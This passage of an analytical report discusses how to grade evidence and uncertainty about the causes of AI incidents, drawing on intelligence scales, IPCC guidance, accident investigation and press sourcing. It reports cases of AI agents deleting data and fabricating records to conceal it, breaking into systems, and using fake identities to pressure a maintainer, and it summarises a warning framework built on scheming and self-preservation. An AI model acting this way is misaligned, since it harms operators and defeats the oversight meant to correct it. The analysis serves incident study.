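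The people who receive the codes also have trouble with them. Samet (1975) asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to face an attack, given reports with different codes, and separately asked them to assign a probability to each code. In a third of cases, the two sets of answers contradicted each other or showed no clear preference. More recently, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated information whose codes paired a good source with poor information, or the reverse. In all three comparisons, they judged poor information from a good source more trustworthy than good information from a poor source, although the question was about the information. When they judged accuracy, the information rating counted slightly more in the most extreme comparison, and neither rating dominated in the other two.

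Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticise the code for its vague criteria. For example, "usually reliable" has no stated success rate, so two careful raters can give the same source different letters. They also suggest that B2 is so common because it presents information as valuable without making the rater look overconfident, which would tempt an incident editor too.

A developer may also be more reliable about what its agent did than about why, and a single reliability letter can't record that difference. The code doesn't grade relevance either, so even a server log rated A1 may reveal nothing about the agent's goal.

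### How well the language works

Whether analysts' probabilities are accurate is a separate question from whether readers understand them. Mandel and Barnes (2014) tested accuracy by comparing 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with what later happened. They measured calibration (whether, for example, about 80 per cent of the events given an 80 per cent probability occurred) and discrimination (whether events that occurred had received higher probabilities than events that did not). The analysts did very well on both. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and more policy-relevant ones.

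This is encouraging for intelligence forecasting but gives weaker support for grading the causes of AI incidents. Analysts eventually learn whether a forecast about an election or a coup was right, but nobody may ever learn why an agent deleted a database. An incident database could test its editors on cases where a full log or an investigation appeared later, though these cases may be atypical because developers choose which logs to release.

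Readers often interpret expressions of likelihood differently from their official definitions. In a questionnaire from around the time of Kent's essay, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", but not of "possible". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the terms of Directive 203 on 924 people. With no guide to the terms, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. When the range stood in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the figure rose to 66 per cent. Participants did little better than with no guide when they could open a table in a separate window, or when a note appeared as they moved the mouse over the term. Databases usually put their definitions on a separate page, which is similar to putting them in a separate window.

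Irwin and Mandel (2023) found that both analysts and non-experts treat likelihood and confidence as related. Stating them in separate sentences removes one source of confusion, but some readers will still take "low confidence" to mean "probably false".

### Words or numbers

If a bracketed range helps readers so much, analysts might do better to give a plain number. Kent called those who favor numbers "mathematicians" and those who prefer words "poets". The 1951 estimate supports the mathematicians, because a number would have exposed the disagreement before publication. Numbers also let people check calibration and calculate with the estimates, as in the bounds on the probability that propositions 3 and 4 are both true.

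Percentages also avoid a problem that Kent noticed with low probabilities. A 30 per cent chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound safe to ignore. If an editor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent emptied a customer database in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, "unlikely" is the correct term under Directive 203, but it doesn't adequately warn readers.

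The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that they look more precise than the evidence allows. PHIA says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that even seven ranges are too many and proposes four. The analyst says that very few of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework, and that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The five-point claim overstates the precision the directive requires, because four of its seven ranges are 15 to 25 points wide.

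Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to ranges like those that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters could make finer distinctions than the official terms express. Like the Canadian study, this one used forecasts whose outcomes later became known. It does not show that an editor who has read two news stories can tell a 60 per cent chance of misalignment from a 65 per cent one.

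Giving a probability as a range answers most of the objection that numbers are falsely precise. "Between 20 and 45 per cent" is no more precise than "unlikely", and it is much harder to misread. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency came close to recording both likelihood and confidence. According to NIU, it tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material. It later discontinued the experiment.

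### The origin of COVID-19

The US agencies' work on the origin of COVID-19 shows how analysts use these scales when the cause is in dispute. The two main explanations were natural exposure to an infected animal and an accident connected with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In August 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an unclassified summary of the agencies' views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council considered natural exposure the most likely cause, with low confidence. One agency, later identified as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), considered a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three other agencies could not settle on either explanation.

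In 2023 the Department of Energy moved to the laboratory explanation with low confidence. According to a declassified report that June, the department and the FBI had reached that conclusion for different reasons. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. The Associated Press reported that the CIA's change was based on new analysis rather than new evidence.

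The low confidence ratings were informative because they showed that these judgements rested on little evidence. Two agencies later changed position, although no decisive discovery had become public. The 2021 summary also identified missing evidence, including clinical samples and full data on the earliest cases, much of which only China could supply. An incident editor is in a similar position when a developer withholds its logs.

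The agencies' split in 2021, five to one in favour of natural exposure, gives some indication of the range of reasonable opinion, and so of how much confidence is justified. It did not make natural exposure 83 per cent likely, because the agencies shared much of the same evidence and most had little confidence in their own conclusions. If competent teams study the same material and disagree, a database should record the disagreement as well as the majority view.

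The wording was less successful, as the 2021 summary put "low confidence" and "most likely" in the same sentence, the kind of combination that Directive 203 was meant to prevent. "Most likely" is also not one of the directive's terms, and it only ranks an explanation above its rivals. If an editor gave misalignment a 40 per cent chance of being the main cause of a deletion, capability failure 35 per cent and a faulty environment 25 per cent, misalignment would be the most likely explanation but still probably wrong. The CIA's "more likely than" has the same limitation, as it is true whether the probability is 51 per cent or 95 per cent.

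### Warning levels for AI loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies another intelligence method, indications and warning, to AI incidents. US agencies developed the method during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. The paper, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, treats an indicator as a behaviour that analysts should watch for and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Its seven indicators include scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition, which means gaining access, tools or other resources beyond what the system was allowed.

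The paper's warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings of the same kind. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system. At Level 4 the incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm, and at Level 5 people can no longer contain the system and the harm is large-scale. The levels are based on setting, spread, the combination of behaviours and severity. Level 4 mentions "evidence of strategic concealment", but no level accounts for how strong such evidence is or how probable the rival explanations are.

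The paper's account of the 2025 deletion by Replit's coding agent shows this effect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the agent recognised its mistake, decided to delete the incorrect records and invented data to hide what it had done. They see a basic logic of self-preservation in this. They cite the AI Incident Database, whose title for the case describes the agent only as having "reportedly" executed unauthorised commands. They drop "reportedly" and add a motive, without a grade to show readers how much of the account is inference.

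In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three sets of incidents at Level 2. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude had reached real companies' systems during security tests, and agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute had taken unapproved actions. The think tank also asked how the prompts in these tests were worded, because the answer would help to distinguish the models' own behaviour from badly specified constraints, but it could assign the level without that answer.

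The levels are hard to apply even to severity. In the most serious British case, an agent used fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Institute for Security and Technology matches this case with unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, which seems to meet the Level 3 condition of two or more indicators in one system.

The larger difficulty in attributing a cause is that the indicators need different kinds of evidence. A server log can show that an agent entered a system without permission, whatever the reason. A claim of scheming already includes a cause, the misaligned goal. An analyst who counts scheming as an observed indication, like unauthorized access, has assumed the answer to proposition 3, and a higher warning level may then rest on that assumption.

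## The IPCC's two scales and their use for causes

For decades, climate scientists have had to grade the disputed causal claim that people are warming the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments, gives its authors one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

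The IPCC appears not to have revised these rules for its seventh assessment. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), for an IPCC workshop, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Drafting of the assessment had begun by then, and the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science volume to expert review in August.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

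IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two scales give nine combinations, from "limited evidence, low agreement" to "robust evidence, high agreement", and confidence increases with both evidence and agreement.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors may assign different levels to findings with the same combination of evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that combination and give no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50 per cent chance. Authors should present findings of low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and should explain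 why they are presenting them. Many claims of misalignment would count as matters of major concern.

A database could adopt two of the note's working practices with very little effort. Authors write a "traceable account" of each key finding, which describes the evidence and how they reconciled conflicts in it. Group members can also write down their own estimates before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

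### When authors may state a likelihood

A likelihood can come from statistics, models or expert judgement, but authors need to know enough to give one. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a confidence level where they can. They may attach a likelihood to a range of values when possible. When they state the probability of an event, their confidence should be high or very high, and they may then omit the confidence level. Readers who know the rules will therefore take "likely" on its own to imply high confidence.

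Intelligence agencies are much more permissive than the IPCC. The CIA's low-confidence judgement on the origin of COVID-19 would not meet the IPCC's condition. A database that followed the IPCC strictly would give no likelihood for the causes of most AI incidents. That would prevent invented figures, but it would also hide the difference between a remote suspicion and a strong one. If a database lets editors state likelihoods on thin evidence, it should print the confidence level with each one.

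The note also treats "about as likely as not" as a statement about probability, so an editor who has no idea what happened should not use it to express a lack of knowledge.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to grade a cause and its effect separately when one depends on the other, because the cause may be in doubt even when the effect would be nearly certain if the cause were present. In the case of the online shop, an editor might be fairly sure that if the ban on touching live data was still in the text the agent was working from, the agent ignored it, but quite unsure whether the ban was still there.

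### The same words with different numbers

The IPCC's likelihood terms look much like those of Directive 203, the American intelligence standard, but the ranges are different.

| IPCC term | IPCC range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% | almost certain | 95–99% |
| very likely | 90–100% | very likely | 80–95% |
| likely | 66–100% | likely | 55–80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | roughly even chance | 45–55% |
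| unlikely | 0–33% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | almost no chance | 1–5% |

Most of the IPCC's ranges, unlike the American ones, are nested, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A cause with a probability of 60 per cent is "likely" to a US analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The two ranges for "likely" overlap only from 66 to 80 per cent, and a reader who doesn't know which scale a database uses can conclude only that the probability is between 55 and 100 per cent. Each record therefore has to name its scale, and anyone who merges records from several databases should compare the numbers rather than the words.

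The IPCC's likelihood scale can also mislead when applied to causes, because several causes can act together. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that if one outcome is "likely", all the alternatives must be "unlikely", but this holds only for outcomes that exclude each other, such as a sea level above or below a certain mark. A wrong settings file and an agent that ignores warnings could both be likely causes of the same incident.

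### How readers understand the terms

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has spent years testing whether the public understands the IPCC's terms as intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the largest of these studies, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper limit. In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC does.

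Budescu's team also randomly assigned participants to two groups. One saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, together with its table of definitions, and the other saw the range beside the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the range shown, the share of estimates that agreed with the official meaning rose from about 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely", from 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely", and from 27 to 40 per cent on average across the four terms. The numbers also made the terms easier to tell apart and brought interpretations in different languages closer together.

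That is an improvement, although most estimates were still wrong even when readers could see the number. In an incident database, the pull towards 50 per cent would make remote suspicions of misalignment look more serious than the editor intended, and well-supported findings look weaker. In an earlier American survey, people's interpretations of the IPCC's terms also varied with their views on climate change, but printed numbers helped whatever those views were. Strong opinions about AI may well affect how people read incident records too. Language is a further problem for a database with an international audience. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

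The ranges themselves may be partly at fault. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues support defining the terms by how people already use them. They worked out new cut-off points from the American answers about everyday usage and tested these on the British and Australian samples. According to Budescu, about 40 per cent of estimates fitted the new definitions, against 26 per cent for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends ranges that do not overlap, with the numbers always printed beside the term. Authors could also narrow a range when they know enough, for example from a standard 60–85 per cent for "likely" to 65–75.

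IPCC authors disagreed about whether any change was needed. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the IPCC should consider the multi-country study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, replied that the officials from 195 countries had understood the current terms and that none had seriously objected. The absence of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because the board behind the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia had also accepted its wording without agreeing on what it meant.

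### How authors use the scales

IPCC authors do not always use the scales consistently. Critics complained that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales were unclear. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood examined three special reports, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice, and found that many of the earlier trends had continued, including a marked increase in the use of confidence terms. Katharine Mach, who helped to write the 2010 note, and several colleagues also found uneven use across the IPCC's working groups. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn argue that the IPCC has not explained clearly enough what its probabilities mean or how confidence relates to them.

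Some of this variation is defensible. Physicists can run a climate model hundreds of times and count the results, while researchers who study adaptation or policy often have a few case studies and no sound way to calculate a probability. The note lets authors choose the measure that fits their evidence. But two teams with similar evidence don't have this reason to choose different scales, and if they do, readers will look for a difference in the findings that isn't there.

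Grading in an incident database will probably be at least as inconsistent, since its editors have less time and work on less familiar material. Requiring an entry on both scales for every graded cause can reduce the problem, because editors then never have to choose between them.

### Detecting a change and attributing it

Climate scientists study causes in two steps. In the first, detection, they show that a change is too large to plausibly result from the climate's natural ups and downs, without explaining why it happened. In the second, attribution, they estimate how much each possible cause contributed.

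For the second step, researchers run climate models with and without each cause and compare the results with observations. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both, and the observations fit the greenhouse pattern. Researchers also estimate how much warming each cause contributed. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC put the warming between 1951 and 2010 at about 0.6 to 0.7 °C, and the likely contribution of natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes at between −0.1 and 0.1 °C. It concluded that human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95 per cent) to have caused more than half of the warming, a claim that is specific enough to test and allows for other causes.

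Scientists could rule out the sun as the main cause because they knew what pattern it would produce and how much its output had changed. They had also estimated how far temperatures drift without outside influence. Few accounts of AI incidents include comparable information. A server log of the deletion at the online shop belongs to the first step because it shows what the agent did. For the second step, investigators need to know what the agent would have done under each rival explanation and how often it deletes data for no apparent reason.

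Studies of single heatwaves and floods offer a way to put a number on this. Researchers estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate, p₁, and in a simulated climate without human emissions, p₀. The share of the present risk that comes from the emissions is then

1 − p₀/p₁

Suppose investigators rerun the shop's task 200 times, and the agent deletes the orders in 12 runs. They then change the software test so that an empty table no longer passes, and the agent deletes the orders in 2 of 200 runs. Being able to pass the test with an empty table then accounts for 1 − 2/12, or about 83 per cent, of the risk, before allowing for random variation in such small counts.

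That would be strong evidence about the agent's goal, but it applies to the real deletion only if the reruns reproduce the original model version, tools and data, which often only the developer can do. It also doesn't show whether the agent was aware of the ban, so investigators would have to vary that separately. And they can test only the explanations they have thought of. If a faulty tool turned a harmless command into a deletion, investigators who used a repaired tool in the rerun would miss the cause.

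### The Australian accident investigators' scale

The closest precedent for grading the cause of a single incident is the method used by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents. The ATSB adopted the IPCC's likelihood terms in early 2007, and Michael Walker and Kym Bills explain the method in its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Investigators call something a contributing safety factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have been less serious, or another contributing safety factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66 per cent.

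Walker and Bills describe this threshold as a compromise. If investigators had to be almost certain, most reports would list few factors and give a shallow explanation, from which other operators could learn little. Under the civil courts' standard of more than 50 per cent, reports would include factors that many people would think contributed only weakly. The bureau had briefly used 75 per cent, and moved to 66 after the IPCC's reports of early 2007 made that definition well known. Walker and Bills considered the difference minimal in practice because such likelihoods are hard to estimate.

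Investigators apply the threshold to each link in a chain of causes. In one example, a ship runs aground after a mistake by its first mate, who was tired because of the shift roster. If the roster probably caused the tiredness and the tiredness probably caused the mistake, each with a likelihood of 67 per cent, the likelihood that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or 45 per cent. Similarly, in an AI incident, it can be probable that training gave an agent the habit of passing tests by any available means, and probable that this habit led to the deletion, yet not probable that training led to the deletion. An editor should therefore grade each link and show which one the figure belongs to.

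The bureau also sets separate requirements for likelihood and evidence. In May 2005 an airliner crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland, killing all 15 people on board. Many experts may have thought that poor teamwork between the pilots had probably contributed, as it has in other crashes. But the investigators had no cockpit voice recording and decided they had too little evidence for that finding. Under the bureau's policy, a general estimate of how often a factor contributes to similar accidents is not enough to support a finding. An editor would fail this test by attributing a deletion to a blunder because most deletions are blunders, or to misalignment because the model has misbehaved in laboratory experiments.

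The bureau still uses the IPCC's terms. According to the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, investigators first check whether a factor existed and then whether it had an influence, which roughly matches the two steps in climate science. At the online shop, they would check whether the ban was in the text the agent was working from, and separately whether the chance to pass the test led to the deletion. If a factor fails these checks but still matters for safety, they can list it as an "other factor that increased risk". That category includes both factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which there was too little evidence to decide, and a database should record the two separately.

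The method drew criticism after the Lockhart River investigation. Australia's aviation regulator argued that 66 per cent might be too low to identify causes reliably. The state coroner thought such a precise figure was unsuitable for human behaviour, and wanted investigators to require stronger evidence for more serious findings. AeroSafety World (2008) reports that two independent assessments, one by the coroner, nevertheless found that most of the criticism from bodies such as the regulator was unwarranted. Walker and Bills replied that the figure was only a guide to what "probable" means, and that every standard of proof, including those used by courts, refers to some level of probability.

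If investigators needed stronger evidence after a fatal accident than after a harmless one, the same pilot error would be recorded less often after fatal accidents, and any study of trends would be distorted. Misalignment is also a serious thing to allege about a company's product, so the editors of an incident database may want stronger evidence for it than for an ordinary malfunction. If they did, the database would undercount misalignment. They would do better to apply one standard to every cause and record thin evidence as low confidence.

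The ATSB has advantages that an incident editor lacks. Witnesses have to answer its investigators even if the answers might incriminate them, and its report on Lockhart River ran to 500 pages (Bills, 2007). But its threshold allows only a yes or no, so a cause with a likelihood of 60 per cent does not count as contributing. A record with a likelihood entry can include that cause along with its likelihood.

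### What "agreement" means when few people have seen the evidence

One axis of the IPCC's grid is agreement, which Skea and colleagues describe as agreement in the literature. Agreement is a useful measure when research groups around the world can analyse the same temperature records and publish different answers. The sixth assessment cited about 60,000 references. By contrast, the only good evidence about an AI incident may be a single log on a company's servers.

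Counting published accounts would be misleading when they all cover the same study, as the OECD monitor's fifteen articles do. On the IPCC's grid, "limited evidence, high agreement" supports more confidence than "limited evidence, low agreement", so an editor who counted repeated stories as agreement would raise the confidence level without any new evidence.

For incidents, agreement should mean agreement among people who have examined the evidence separately and could have reached different conclusions. Matching grades from two editors who have read the same reports do not count. If only the developer has seen the log, the editor should record that nobody can assess agreement yet. The grid is better suited to Amazon's outage in December 2025, because both the employees and the company may have had inside knowledge. Their dispute indicates low agreement about the cause, and newspapers repeating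 the company's statement would not change that.

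## Press accounts

Most incident records start from news stories. Reporters can usually establish that an event occurred, whom it harmed and what each party says about it, because they can interview customers, look at public outputs and ask the company for a reply. They can rarely see the prompt, the configuration or the other text the model was working from, and they can seldom rerun the task to find out whether the behaviour recurs. A good story may therefore establish that the event happened and that the system's action produced it, but contain almost nothing about the system's goal or what it understood.

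### Grok's replies about South Africa

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. The replies were public, and reporters at CNBC obtained similar ones from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'*, so there is no reasonable doubt that the event happened.

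The cause was harder to find. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* appeared before xAI had explained anything, so the two computer scientists it interviewed, Matthew Guzdial and Mark Riedl, could judge only from Grok's outputs. Both pointed to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Riedl also suggested that a round of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) might have gone wrong, leaving the model to apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. Another possibility was that somebody at xAI had deliberately strengthened the topic inside the model. Anthropic had done this openly in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Anthropic had to find the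 parts of the network that represented the bridge before it could amplify them.

These explanations differ in where the tendency lies. Faulty fine-tuning would give the model itself a disposition to raise the subject, whereas someone who edits the prompt leaves the model as it was and gives it a new instruction. The replies can help to choose between the two only if they are more probable under one than under the other:

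P(edit | replies) / P(disposition | replies) = [P(edit) / P(disposition)] × [P(replies | edit) / P(replies | disposition)]

Digressions about South Africa are likely under either cause, so the last ratio is close to 1 and the replies barely change the odds.

Guzdial found two clues that favoured an edit to the prompt. Grok was ignoring the questions, whereas a subtler change to the model should have affected only relevant ones, and the change looked too quick and careless for retraining. But Golden Gate Claude also digressed on unrelated questions, and its designers had changed the model's internal workings, not its prompt. The timing is a better clue, though a company can also put a badly trained version online and withdraw it within hours. Suppose a news editor started at even odds and judged the timing three times as likely if the prompt had been edited as if fine-tuning had gone wrong.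 The odds would become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent for the edit. That is a reasonable lead, but the factor of three is a guess about how xAI works, and more replies from Grok could not test it.

Late the next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said its review process for prompt changes had failed to stop this, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The announcement is stronger evidence than a third expert opinion would be, because xAI, unlike the two scientists, could look at the prompt.

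It also contains claims that need separate grades. The outside experts' reasoning supports the claim that somebody edited the prompt, but not the claim that the edit was unauthorised. Only xAI's statement supports the second claim, which suited the company better than admitting that managers had approved the change. xAI did not name the person responsible.

It is also unclear whether the edit explains the whole behaviour. Riedl pointed out that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially if these conflict with others. The new instruction may have told Grok what position to take when the subject came up, and Grok may have wrongly applied it to baseball. In that case, a human instruction and a capability failure both contributed. The edited text would help to settle this, and Futurism reported that the scholar Zeynep Tufekci had got Grok to produce what purported to be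 a verbatim copy. A model can sometimes repeat its system prompt, which is part of its input, but it can also make one up.

The machine-written labels don't help here because they conflict. OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) labels the event a "malfunction", while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* labels it "Human" and "Intentional".

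An earlier episode was much easier to explain because users could at the time read Grok's system prompt as well as its answers. In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They found this likely cause before xAI said anything. An xAI cofounder then confirmed that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, as Fortune (2025) reported.

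After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts. Outsiders can use these to check a stated cause only if the published text matches the text in use. In July 2025, the company blamed antisemitic replies on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

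### Kiro and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter in its report on the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. GeekWire presented their account alongside the rebuttal that Amazon published on its website.

| Question | Financial Times, as reported by GeekWire | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | An AWS system, for 13 hours | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
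| What did Kiro do? | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The rebuttal does not address this |
| What allowed it? | Engineers let the tool make changes | User error: a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access permissions |
| Was there another outage? | Employees described a second one involving AI tools | None that affected AWS |

Both sides accept that an outage occurred and that an AI tool was involved. Amazon called the tool's involvement a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. This concession is good evidence that the tool was involved, because Amazon sells these tools and had reason to deny it. It does not confirm that a command from Kiro took the service down.

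Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or through manual action. This argument counts against a special role for Kiro only if an engineer with the same permissions would probably also have chosen to delete the environment.

The Financial Times account reveals less about Kiro's reasoning than it seems to. It relies on unnamed employees, and the published accounts include no log. Even if the employees described Kiro's choice correctly, rebuilding a faulty environment from scratch is an ordinary repair in cloud computing. Kiro may have mistaken the environment for a disposable copy, or its instructions may have allowed a rebuild. It may also have ignored a restriction to finish the task, which would be a reason to suspect misalignment. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the engineers' request, the restrictions and warnings in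 the text Kiro was working from, and the results of repeated runs. Neither side has published any of these, so an editor has no basis for estimating the likelihood of misalignment.

The dispute over a second outage shows why an editor should record exactly what a company denies. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was disputing which part of the company the event belonged to, so it would be wrong to summarise the denial as "Amazon denies a second outage".

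### How to count independent sources

Circular reporting occurs when a claim seems to have several independent sources but they all go back to one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), its record of the Kiro outage, lists five reports. Three are news articles from The Verge, Engadget and Gizmodo that all credit the Financial Times. The fourth is Amazon's rebuttal, and the fifth is a blog post that opens with the same story about Kiro's decision. The original Financial Times article is not on the list. Unless the blogger had inside knowledge, the five reports contain only two sources on the cause, the Financial Times's informants and Amazon.

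Independent reports are stronger evidence than reports that repeat one another. Suppose, using the same odds as for Grok, that a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report makes the claim 75 per cent likely. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is about 96 per cent. If two of the three merely repeat the other, the probability should stay at 75 per cent.

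The Financial Times story's four informants may not be independent sources. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem on the outage. If all four learned about Kiro's decision from that document, their agreement shows only that they read it the same way. An editor who can't find out how each of them knew should count them as one source.

An article can report some points first-hand and repeat others from another outlet. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters story that repeated the Financial Times account of Kiro and added a statement that AWS had emailed to Reuters. The story is direct evidence of Amazon's position but adds no further evidence of what Kiro did.

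Editors therefore have to count sources separately for each claim. The record of the Grok incident has 22 reports. Many journalists could see the replies directly, so the claim that Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations has many independent witnesses. On the cause, at least eleven of the reports give xAI's explanation in their titles or opening lines, and those eleven count as one source. Headlines can also omit the attribution. A New York Times headline in the record states as fact that an employee's change caused the behaviour, while the article's first sentence attributes the explanation to xAI.

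The Grok coverage was partly circular. On the day of the incident, news outlets reported Grok's replies that it appeared to have received instructions to discuss the subject. In an exchange described by Futurism, Grok cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. Anyone who treated that answer as confirmation of the news stories would have counted the stories twice. CNBC found that Grok's account of itself had changed by the next morning.

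An editor can write down one claim and trace it in each article to a person with direct knowledge of the fact or a firsthand document. Articles that trace back to the same origin count once. If one origin may have relied on another, or an article's origin isn't given, the editor should count them as one source unless there is evidence that they are independent. This will sometimes make the count too low, but a count that is too high is worse because people have no reason to recheck a record that already looks well confirmed.

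Tracing a claim to its origin also makes corrections easier to catch. In March 2026, the Financial Times linked AI-written code to outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon complained that other media kept repeating the story after the newspaper had corrected parts of it. Amazon is an interested party here too, but an editor who knows that ten articles rely on the same original can check the original for corrections.

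### Internal documents in news stories

Some journalists obtain the evidence that press accounts usually lack. The March 2026 story relied partly on such evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen internal Amazon documents naming "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". It would make little sense to grade such a document like a rewritten news item just because both appeared in the press.

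The evidence tier should depend on the evidence, not on its publisher. An internal company document belongs in the same tier whether a newspaper or an anonymous blogger prints it. Likewise, xAI's announcement about Grok is a developer disclosure wherever it appears, and an article in a respected newspaper that only quotes it is no better as evidence of the cause. In February 2025, the X users who pointed to the instruction in Grok's prompt had better evidence of a cause than any number of articles describing the chatbot's answers.

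An outlet's reputation still matters when judging whether the document is genuine and the quotation accurate. In the Admiralty code, it would affect the letter grade for the source's reliability.

A document also supports only the claims it contains. The words quoted from Amazon's papers show that somebody at the company thought AI-assisted changes had contributed to several incidents, but not which incidents or what any tool did. According to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before the staff meeting about the outages. That person may have been correcting a mistake or trying to avoid embarrassment. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the likely causes are a capability failure and a faulty environment, and the phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" would be compatible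 with both.

If a newspaper published the full log of the agent at the online shop, an editor could treat it as a log and check whether the ban on touching live data was still in the text the agent was working from. If the newspaper reported only that "logs show the agent ignored the ban", that would be a journalist's interpretation of the log and belong in the press tier. When an article prints a few lines of a log, only those lines qualify for the higher tier, since the missing ones might include the point where the ban dropped out of the agent's text.

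Atherton and McGregor observe that the strongest records often combine institutions' own documents with journalism. When the cause is disputed, this combination helps only if the journalist had some independent access.

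## User logs, screenshots and transcripts

People who use AI systems often have a copy of the exchange, which reporters lack, and many post it online when a system does something alarming. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for such posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They counted 698 incidents, a figure that news outlets in several countries repeated.

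### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

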